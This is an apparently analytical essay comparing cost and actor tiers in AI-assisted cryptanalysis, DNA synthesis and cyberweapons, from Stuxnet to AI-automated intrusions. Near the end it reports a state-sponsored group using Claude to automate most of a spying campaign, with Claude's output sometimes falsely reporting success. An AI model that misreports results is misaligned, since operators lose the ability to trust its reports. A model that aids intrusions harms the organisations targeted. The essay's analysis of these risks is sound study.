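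Each of the two searches reportedly cost about $100,000. A company, a well-funded university group or a criminal organisation could afford that, but it would also need access to a comparable model and someone who could direct it. One search produced a result that ended a candidate standard, while the other's result had no practical use, so the price of a search is a poor guide to how dangerous its result will be.

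### The lattice papers of 30 November

NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on the work of an internal research version of its Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with the kind of structure that both standards use. The other three support the security of lattice encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

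Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the results to several cryptographers, who formed a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of the standards, and with assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computing and are still far beyond anyone's reach. The panel added that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

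The work needed to break the versions of lattice systems that Anthropic attacked grows much more slowly with the length of each component than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that length fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so they do not grow in the way that helps the attack most. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks for ordinary computers, which build on an OpenAI result about the limits of fast computation and are only slightly faster in theory than earlier ones.

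*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. The panel still advised organisations to keep moving to them, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It recommended using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Many websites already combine schemes. Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm.

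CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. This would help forecasters as much as cryptographers. A successful search shows how much effort one discovery took, but to estimate the chance that the next search will succeed, forecasters also need to know how many have failed.

### The weaknesses that remain secret

In a more serious disclosure two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement on 2 December that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once.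 Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a mathematician who works on cryptography as calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not disclose the affected systems or the cost of the searches or of an attack. The government had not disclosed these details by 6 December either. That day, Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*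 that nobody had disclosed whether the discoveries crack a system or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

Most outsiders who have tried to work out what is affected suspect elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the NSA's new guidance with its standing advice. He concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and a larger curve might do for the time being. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. The government or the AI companies had evidently briefed Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Soghoian (2026) collects these views in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and warns that some may not be based on inside information.

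The guidance is weaker evidence that the listed algorithms are broken than it may look. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA does not currently approve any of them for national security systems, and that the guidance does not describe them as broken. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if RSA of that size had been broken. Prince's advice to assume that RSA is affected may have been just a precaution. P-256 is the most plausible candidate, but nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed it.

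Even confirmation would leave open who could carry out an attack. Cryptographers call a system broken once any attack beats its intended strength. If an attack on P-256 needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of the expected 2¹²⁸, the curve would be broken, but no government could carry out the attack. An attack needing 2⁶⁵ steps would be close to the first SHA-1 collision, which took roughly 2⁶³ operations. This comparison is rough because a step in one attack can take more computation than a step in another, but it shows that the actor tier depends mostly on the number of steps, which the companies and the government are keeping secret.

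Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, so finding them did not require a government, though it did require models that the public cannot use. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than any other organisation in the country, already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can say whether it did, but if so, this capability began with a state and reached companies once AI could do some of the mathematicians' work.

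Earlier confidence in the curves had a narrower basis than it seemed. Cryptographers had long suspected a backdoor in P-256 and related curves because the NSA supplied some of the numbers used to generate them. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that work by Anthropic researchers removed much of that suspicion in October. But a curve can have an undiscovered weakness even if nobody tampered with it.

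### Secrecy and the rush to replace

Once an attack is published, others can use it without having to discover it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures may delay others, as secrecy did with the gas centrifuge, but other researchers now know that there is something to find and, from public speculation, where to look.

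The companies have been less consistent about whether to search at all. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Five days after the report, OpenAI and Anthropic defended such testing, saying it gives defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two positions are compatible if the tests are small and closely controlled, but the companies have not explained which tests they consider acceptable.

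Defenders have brought their deadlines forward despite the missing details. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Google had already set a deadline of 2029. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in June, but reports differ on its deadlines. Otto writes that it moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin write that agencies have until 2035 overall but must protect their most important systems by 2030, or 2031 for digital signatures. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

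Soghoian fears that replacing encryption in a rush would mean an upgrade on the scale of the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and expects it to cost more and take down some important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and calls the replacement a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Whether he is right depends on whether an attack still needs a state's resources or a small group could soon carry one out, and outsiders cannot yet tell.

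## DNA synthesis: falling prices and the skill they leave out

Chip prices were a good guide to who could search for a DES key, because chips made up nearly the whole cost and a code-breaker who bought them had nearly everything the job required. The price of DNA is a weaker guide to who can work with dangerous viruses, because that work also takes skill that a buyer may not have. Around 2000, people who worried about biological weapons began to follow the price of DNA, which was falling fast, and many concluded that almost anyone would soon be able to do such work. The price fell roughly as they expected for about ten years.

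### Reading DNA and writing it

DNA stores hereditary information as a sequence of four chemical units, or bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A sequencer reads the order of the bases in a sample, and a synthesiser makes new DNA in whatever order the user specifies (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2023). The sequencer's output and the synthesiser's input are both text files.

Security specialists cared more about writing DNA. Governments had controlled dangerous viruses mainly by restricting who could hold samples, and that control is weaker if a laboratory can start from a published sequence. The price per base was easy to track because it is a single number that forecasters can compare from year to year, and some DNA suppliers advertise it. It leaves out the skill needed to use the DNA, which has no advertised price.

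### The Carlson curves

Rob Carlson, then a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, began collecting figures on price and productivity in the summer of 2000, while writing an essay about biotechnology in 2050. So little was in print that he had to phone people for rough estimates. Carlson (2022) recalls that when he submitted the results to a journal, one reviewer was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". The paper came out in 2003, and its plots soon became known as the Carlson curves.

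According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014), the paper opened by stating that the home molecular laboratory "is not far off", and it called the spread of skills "inevitable". But in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (Carlson, 2005), Carlson wrote that he had not meant the curves as "a quantitative prediction of the future" and was not proposing a Moore's law for biology. He still guessed that productivity would rise at least as fast as the curves suggested, reasoning that biology was cheap and ought to change faster than chip making, where companies had to plan around factories that cost billions.

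The prices below come from Carlson's 2022 data, except the 2026 price, which is the median in *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages* (2026), a survey of four companies' advertised prices. The last column projects gene prices from 2003, assuming they kept halving about every 18 months, as they had since 1999. Carlson did not make this forecast.

| Year | Reading one base | Writing one base of a gene | Writing, if the 1999–2003 trend had continued |
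|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $0.05 | $4 | $4 |
| 2006 | $0.00075 | $1 | $1 |
| 2009 | $0.000008 | $0.39 | $0.26 |
| 2014 | $0.0000016 | $0.15 | $0.03 |
| 2017 | – | $0.02 | $0.007 |
| 2026 | – | $0.11 | $0.0001 |

Between 2003 and 2014, the price of reading a base of DNA fell by a factor of about 30,000, and the price of writing one fell by a factor of about 27. Carlson's entries for reading in 2015 to 2017 are another thousand times lower, which would put a human genome at about $5. Those entries must reflect an error or a change of measure, since a genome still cost about $1,500 in late 2015. The Stanford review put the cost at $600 by 2023. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, Carlson (2025) highlights a sequencer that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs only about an hour of a person's time to start a run.

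His guess about productivity therefore held up very well for reading DNA. Nobody outside the industry can check it for writing it, because manufacturers have released no new synthesis machines with relevant performance figures since 2008.

### Why writing did not keep getting cheaper

The extended trend was almost exactly right for 2006 but about six times too low by 2014. In February 2014, Carlson wrote in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* that prices "have stopped falling precipitously". Jefferson and colleagues went further and wrote that the price of gene synthesis had more or less stagnated at around $0.30 since 2008. That overstates the slowdown, since Carlson's figures show that the price fell by more than half between 2009 and 2014.

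Prices after 2014 are less clear. Carlson puts genes at two cents a base in 2017, but the four companies advertised between 7 and 15 cents in August 2026. The price probably did not quintuple. Carlson's figures come from price surveys and interviews with people in the industry, and large customers often don't pay the list price. Carlson's 2017 price was three times what the old trend predicted for that year, while the advertised prices were about a thousand times what it predicted for August 2026. The trend had prices reaching that advertised level around 2011.

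Even summaries of the same years give different figures for the fall in the cost of gene synthesis. The 2023 Stanford review reports a hundredfold fall from 2005 to 2015. *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) reports a fall of about 250-fold in ten years, while Carlson's table gives 25-fold from 2007 to 2017. Noyce and Evans took every point on their graph from Carlson except the latest, so one recent quotation from the cheap end of the market may account for most of the difference between their figure and Carlson's.

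Carlson gives several explanations for the slowdown. By 2014, rent, insurance and wages made up more of the price of short strands than chemicals did. The industry also could not rely on demand growing with performance, as chip makers could. Each new generation of electronics needs more transistors, but a company that has found the gene it wants needs, in principle, only one copy to make billions of products. Demand for synthetic DNA did rise, but the price fell about as fast, and as far as Carlson could tell, the industry's total revenue hardly grew in the ten years to 2022. Many sellers went bankrupt or were absorbed by other companies.

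Some DNA synthesis companies had been selling below cost, so investors' losses paid for part of the fall in price. Carlson wrote that there was "no technological determinism here" and thought prices might occasionally rise once the surviving companies could no longer afford to sell at a loss.

### What expert bodies expected

In a report of December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government had set up in 2005, described DNA synthesis as routine and widely accessible. It considered the laboratory work needed to get a virus from the DNA to be the limiting step and something of an art. The board paid more attention to access in a later report. Jefferson and colleagues quote the board as expecting that, as the techniques became easier and cheaper, their users would include high-school students and hobbyists with no link to a university.

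Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues (2007) published the best-known forecast of the period in *Synthetic Genomics*, after a 20-month study with a core group of 14 other specialists. They found at least 45 companies worldwide that could supply DNA the length of a gene or longer, at prices that many researchers could afford and that were "rapidly dropping". New kinds of users were also appearing, such as engineers looking for tools.

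*Living Legos* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) reports the conclusion that building a virus was still too difficult to be a terrorist threat. It also reports a forecast that, with some exceptions, building a virus would remain harder than obtaining one by other means for another five years, but that in ten years "the situation might be reversed".

This forecast was reasonable in 2007, but it is nearly impossible to mark right or wrong. "Might" has no probability attached, and it is unclear for whom the situation would be reversed. The answer could easily differ between a virology department and an amateur. The cryptographers' 1996 table listed a budget for each class of attacker, so EFF could test it with its machine two years later.

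Jefferson and colleagues report that the Chinese delegation told a review of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, that "even some individuals are now able" to make deadly viruses. No public case supported this claim. The researchers complain that people in this debate regularly describe a speculative future as if it had already arrived.

### What laboratories did in public

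| Made public | Result | Team | Reported time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Poliovirus made from synthetic DNA | University researchers, funded by the Pentagon | One year or three | – |
| 2010 | Bacterium with a synthetic genome | Private research institute | About 15 years | About $40 million |
| 2018 | Horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox | University laboratory | Six months | About $100,000 plus labour |

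The times and costs are approximate. *Living Legos* says the poliovirus team took about a year, while Kushner, in *A Pox on Us All*, says three, and they may be counting different parts of the project. The 2010 cost comes from press reports and covers a long research programme, so it is the cost of a first build, including the failures.

The horsepox figures caused the most argument. David Evans, who led the work at the University of Alberta, described the project to a World Health Organization committee on smallpox research in November 2016, more than a year before publication. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* pointed out that horsepox itself is no threat to people, but the committee was concerned about related viruses. According to Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn*, the committee concluded in its report that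 society could no longer "entirely rid itself of the threat of smallpox".

The committee also wrote that the method had not required "exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills", or much money or time. Lifeboat Foundation's *Experts Debate the Risks of Made-to-Order DNA* reports that Evans rejects this description. He and his co-author Ryan Noyce wrote that the work takes "advanced scientific training, insider knowledge, and infrastructure that is not widely accessible". They had a motive for saying so, because critics were accusing them of publishing instructions.

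Outside reviewers agreed with them, though. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that such work was technically challenging and would remain so after publication. They added that the experiment had demonstrated something specialists already assumed to be possible. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, explain what the $100,000 and six months leave out. The laboratory had developed its procedures over many years and already had the skills and materials. (Two people worked on both reviews, so these are not quite two separate opinions.)

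The reported sum covers only one more project at a laboratory that had already paid for everything else, so it is a poor guide to either first-build cost or follower cost. Much of the disagreement with the committee is probably over the word "exceptional", because people who advise on smallpox research for a living see the skills of a good poxvirus laboratory as ordinary.

### The case that skill is the barrier

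Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two scholars of weapons programmes, have made the fullest case that forecasters focused on the wrong obstacle. They studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes in depth and concluded that intangible barriers, especially tacit knowledge and the organisation needed to share it, limit the spread of these weapons more than the difficulty of obtaining materials does. Both programmes had state funding and still depended on experienced teams.

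The record of terrorist groups fits this view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and university-trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological programme failed. This is only one case, and a group may also fail because it is badly led or unlucky.

Vogel also interviewed the researchers behind the 2002 poliovirus work. According to Jefferson and colleagues, she found that one of the hardest steps relied on a craft skill that only people who did it often had, and that the published method did not mention this. Someone with the paper, the sequence and the money would therefore not have known that they needed the skill.

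Jefferson and colleagues divide tacit knowledge into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. The first could be written down, but nobody has bothered or wanted to do so. The second is bodily, like a musician's fingering, and a person gets it only by practising. The third belongs to a team whose members know different things and have learned to work together. Better manuals help with the first kind but do little for a person working alone who lacks the other two.

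Some of the evidence that laboratory skills are hard to learn comes from harmless projects. iGEM is an annual competition in which undergraduates engineer cells to do something new. Although professors help the teams, one student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. An observer of two other teams described repeated failures in experiments with supposedly standard parts. Members of an amateur biology group in Manchester found that the hardest part of a simple exercise was handling a pipette, the tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said this had taken weeks to learn.

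This evidence shows that beginners find biology hard, but not that a determined group would be unable to hire or train competent people. The historical programmes are better evidence on that point, although most of them took place before genes could be ordered by mail.

### The reply that skill can be bought

Other scholars accept that tacit knowledge matters but expect it to matter less over time. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, then at MIT, described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". The field's stated aim is to make biology easier to engineer by using standard parts that behave predictably. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, expected the field's tools to end up in commercial kits.

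There are good precedents for a service or machine replacing skill. In the early 1970s, Har Gobind Khorana and 17 colleagues spent years making a single gene of 207 base pairs. By 2008, according to *Living Legos*, a customer could order much longer pieces by phone. The customer could do this without Khorana's skill because a company had built it into a service. Sequencing also went from labour-intensive work in 2000 to running a machine that needs an hour of attention.

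Skill at a given step can become a product, but a project has many steps, and companies automate those with enough legitimate customers to cover the cost. At a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in 2014, synthetic biologists compared their field with aircraft manufacture. Aircraft makers assemble well-understood parts systematically, but this has not enabled the public to build airliners. Standard parts reduce the need for craft at some steps and create a need for new skills at others.

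Jefferson and colleagues also noticed that if synthetic biology delivers what its founders promised investors and governments, tacit knowledge becomes less of a barrier and the danger grows. Anyone who argues that the danger is small because the work is still an art is therefore also implying that the founders oversold the field. Some people, including Carlson, both promoted the field and warned about it, and both messages depended on biology getting easier quickly.

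Buying skill is also harder for a group that has to hide its purpose, because it cannot tell a contract laboratory exactly what it wants, as a drug company can. The price a legitimate customer pays therefore understates how hard it is for such a group to get the same skill. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether an AI system could supply the missing skill without asking what it is for.

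### Price and actor tier

Carlson pointed out in 2014 that most of the cost of a project lies in putting DNA to work in an organism and testing the result. The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. If DNA makes up a share *s* of a project's cost and its price falls by a factor of *k*, with everything else unchanged, then

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*

If a firm developing an enzyme for washing powder spends a fifth of its budget on DNA, a hundredfold fall in the price of DNA reduces the project's cost to 0.8 + 0.002, or about 80% of what it was. Free DNA would save hardly any more. A graph of DNA prices therefore makes the change look much larger than it is for the whole project.

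Between 2002 and 2016, the year Evans told the committee about horsepox, the price of writing a base of DNA fell from $8 to $0.03 in Carlson's table, a factor of more than 250. At both the start and the end of that period, the teams publicly known to have made a virus from synthesised DNA were specialised university laboratories. Those laboratories could take on more ambitious projects by 2016, but there is no public sign that amateurs had made a virus this way.

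These teams also had far fewer resources than a state, although the Pentagon funded one of them. Even in 2002, when DNA cost $8 a base, teams outside government could do such work. But a weapon involves more than making a virus in a laboratory, and none of these projects tested what else a weapon would require.

The curve did predict who would be able to buy DNA. Carlson wrote in his book *Biology Is Technology*, as quoted on the blog The Technium, that the few thousand dollars then needed for a gene should pay for "much larger constructs" in five to ten years. By his own figures, the same money bought about 17 times as much DNA in 2017 as in 2010. His forecast about home laboratories was less successful, although amateurs did set up community laboratories and some work at home.

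Later forecasts of access have been just as confident. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* estimates that a new biotechnology can now pass in under four and a half years from a few well-resourced specialists to individuals with little money or training. That may be true of some techniques, but the synthesis of whole viruses was still specialist work 14 years after its first public success. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) gives a longer timeline, predicting that biotechnology will spread as personal computers did "within the next two decades", a change that Carlson thought in 2003 was not far off.

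In 2014 Carlson advised tracking progress in every part of the work, including building, testing and measurement, and not just the price of reading and writing DNA. This would forecast the tier better, but most of those parts consist of people's time and experience, which have no list prices to plot.

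## Cyberweapons, from Stuxnet to attacks run by AI

Anyone can copy a finished computer program at almost no cost, but not the skill in a virology laboratory. Cyberweapons should therefore spread from states to smaller groups more easily than bombs or biological viruses, unless most of the work lies outside the code. Experts disagreed about this after Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

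Stuxnet is a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. A researcher at a small antivirus company first reported it in public on 12 July 2010. Most specialists believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has officially said so. It is the first attack over a computer network known to have caused physical damage across a border.

### Two forecasts from one worm

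Some experts expected weapons like Stuxnet to spread quickly. Several former senior US officials were already arguing that the internet favours weak actors over strong ones, because attack keeps getting easier and defence harder. Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, calls this the "Cyber Revolution" thesis in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). Stuxnet seemed to confirm it, and once the worm escaped, anyone could study its code.

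IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog* reports an extreme version of this view from an event held by the security company Kaspersky. IceFog was a tool for spying, while Stuxnet wrecked machinery, so a forecaster can learn very little about the price of a second Stuxnet from the claimed ten-thousandfold drop.

Lindsay drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. He argues that turning code into a weapon that does a particular kind of physical damage is complicated, so these weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He debated this with Lucas Kello, of Oxford University, in *A Cyber Disagreement* in 2014. Kello had written that cyberweapons were widely affordable and that defending against them was enormously expensive. Lindsay replied that Iran had neglected cheap precautions, and that after Stuxnet was discovered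 it got free expert help from the world's security researchers. He also asked why there had not been more major attacks if attacking was so easy.

His main figure was $300 million, which the Bush administration had reportedly authorised for "joint covert projects" against Iran's nuclear programme. That budget may have covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the staff, equipment and experience that the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad had already paid for. Like the $100,000 reported for horsepox, it was the cost of adding a project at organisations that already had nearly everything they needed.

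Neither camp gave a date or a probability, so their forecasts can only be judged on the actor tier.

### What Stuxnet cost each side

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, estimated what the attackers and defenders had spent. Slayton (2017) summarises the result in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*: the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, while each side seemed to value the fate of Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. Slayton cites the revenue that the United States and Iran both gave up over the programme as evidence of how much the two governments cared.

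A much higher figure comes from a Dutch press report, which Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, treats with caution. The public estimates differ by a factor of about ten, partly because they cover different things:

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim at Kaspersky's event | $100 million | Developing the software |
| Lindsay | $300 million | A covert budget, without the agencies' existing resources |
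| Slayton | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The attackers' side of the operation |
| Dutch press report | Over $1 billion | Developing the software |

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) attributes Stuxnet's great expense to intelligence. Breaking into a computer network can be cheap, but controlled damage to a plant requires knowing how its engineers run it. Much of that knowledge is tacit. The engineers pass it on to each other and never store it on a computer, so the attackers needed human spies. A later press investigation, described in Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran*, found that an agent working as an engineer at Natanz had installed the worm there.

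Slayton estimates that all this set Iran back by less than three months. The Dutch investigation put the delay at several years, but the lower figure fits better with Lindsay's account, in which the designers restrained the weapon to avoid discovery. Even a short delay could have been worth the money. If delaying Iran was worth $10 billion a year, three months would be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers probably spent. A group with less at stake would have had no reason to spend as much as they did, even if it could.

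Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that researchers could get better data from the many public breaches and from war games. Slayton replied that Stuxnet deserves study because other states want to do the same thing. Public breaches are also a poor basis for estimating costs, because successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the first-build cost. When Slayton asked an organiser of an NSA exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took, the organiser said nobody counted. She acknowledges that her own figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

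### The Pentagon's six tiers

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary, ranked attackers by resources in January 2013. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) has six tiers in three pairs:

| Tiers | What the attacker can do | Money | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Use flaws that are already known | $40 to $4,000 for a ready-made toolkit | A vast number of people |
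| III and IV | Discover new flaws | Better funded, with large professional teams in Tier IV | Criminals and states |
| V and VI | Create flaws in well-protected systems | Billions of dollars, over years | A few states, such as the United States, China and Russia |

The billions pay for an organisation that can run many operations at once, so they don't contradict Slayton's much lower figure for a single operation. Most actors in the table are far below this level. But the board pointed out that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools "developed and exposed by others", and that a state can lend its capabilities to an outside group that acts for it. Either would let an actor use a weapon it could not have built.

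The Defense Science Board also had evidence from military exercises in which small teams of the Pentagon's own hackers, working for a short time with tools from the internet, disrupted US forces so badly that the organisers typically had to start again without the hackers. The board argued that if "a few smart people, in a few days" could do this, a determined state could do far more. That is reasonable, but the disruption reflected weak defences as much as the ability of small teams. The organiser whom Slayton questioned also warned that such exercises are artificial and exist to teach.

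### Stolen, bought and rented weapons

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely traced to the NSA. Within a month one of them was part of WannaCry, a worm that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya, which started in Ukraine that June, used the same tool and destroyed data permanently. The White House later put its damage at about $10 billion.

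People who expected code to spread were right about the speed but only partly right about who would use it. The American and British governments attributed the two most damaging cases to states, WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia's military. But North Korea is poor, and ordinary criminals soon used the same tool to make money from other people's computers.

Governments can also buy hacking tools from companies. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells software that secretly takes over a phone, and says that it sells only to governments. According to a price list that The New York Times obtained in 2016, NSO charged $1.15 million to spy on a customer's first ten phones, including a $500,000 installation fee. The Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or similar tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Most of them could hardly have developed such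 tools themselves.

This market depends on the law as well as money. The legal blog Law in Action quotes a Wall Street Journal report on Meta's lawsuit against NSO for targeting WhatsApp users. In 2025, a jury ordered NSO to pay $168 million. A judge cut this to $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, which the company had said could put it out of business.

The developers of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, often lend it to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023. In May 2021, one such attack reached the business computers of the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast, and led the company to shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution. A criminal group had disrupted national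 infrastructure without the knowledge of machinery that Stuxnet required.

### Why sabotage did not spread with the code

To the cost of finding an attack, *F*, and of carrying it out once, *E*, sabotage adds a third term, *K*, for what the attacker has to learn about each target:

cost of *N* attacks = *F* + *N* × (*K* + *E*)

Theft removes *F*, and purchase or rental spreads it over many customers, but neither reduces *K* much. WannaCry and most ransomware can work with a low *K*, because a criminal who wants money doesn't much care which company pays. For Stuxnet, *K* was very large, and it would be nearly as large for an attack on a different plant, even if the attacker had all the original code.

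A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar point about electricity grids, where an attacker needs specialised knowledge of the equipment and sometimes a test facility. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) adds that tests can destroy the equipment, so the developer may need to buy a second or third expensive machine.

The record since 2010 fits this fairly well. Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later. In 2022 a self-described group of independent hackers claimed responsibility for an attack that started a fire at an Iranian steelworks, but many specialists suspect a state was behind it. Some years after Stuxnet, the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute noted that nobody had observed a large-scale cyberattack by terrorists. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, the interviewer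 remarks that past operations were often messier and less successful than the press reported.

So each forecast was right about a different kind of weapon. Tools for breaking into ordinary computers spread to poorer states and criminals within months or years, while precise sabotage stayed almost entirely with states. The finding about sabotage is less certain, because the lack of known cases outside states may reflect a lack of motive rather than of ability. Criminals can earn a great deal from ransomware but would gain little from wrecking a centrifuge.

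### Skilled people

The cost of building a new tool still matters, because old ones stop working. In *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?* (2016), Smeets described what raises and lowers that cost. It falls as developers reuse code, specialise and learn from their mistakes. Malware that wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 contained at least four serious coding errors, and later Iranian malware seemed more careful. Costs rise as defenders improve, and a single software update can make a weapon useless overnight, so its owner has to keep producing new ones. That takes staff whom private companies would pay much more, and a military commander had recently told a conference that people were the main problem.

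In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues listed almost 200 tasks in a project to build a first nuclear weapon. Smeets wanted somebody to do the same for cyberweapons. Until somebody did, he thought, nobody would have any basis for saying whether cyberweapons were getting cheaper. Slayton doubts that precise predictions are possible at all, because each computer system is complicated in its own way.

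If skilled people are the main barrier, AI could lower it directly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research from 2017 which found that these people were scarce, that they took about three weeks on average to turn a newly discovered flaw into a usable exploit, and that their expertise went out of date in about three years. The paper argues that AI could replace much of this labour and allow far more attacks.

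Anthropic published the first detailed case in November 2025. It reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. According to the website *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the group automated 80 to 90% of its operations. People still made the most important decisions and had to check Claude's work, because its output sometimes included false reports of success.

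If the automated work was typical of the whole operation, a job for ten people would need only one or two. That probably overstates the saving in labor, because the decisions left to people may have needed the most skill. The case shows that an attacker could do much of the work with a company's publicly available AI, but it doesn't show what a small group could do, since these attackers apparently had a state behind them.

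### What a flaw costs to find

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI similarly limited a security version of GPT-5.5 to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

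Anthropic reported that about a thousand runs on one operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most notable flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic cautioned that this figure only makes sense with hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The $20,000 figure is a better guide to what a search costs because it includes the failed runs. It is a fifth of what each of Anthropic's searches for weaknesses in encryption reportedly cost that summer.

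In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition for defensive systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

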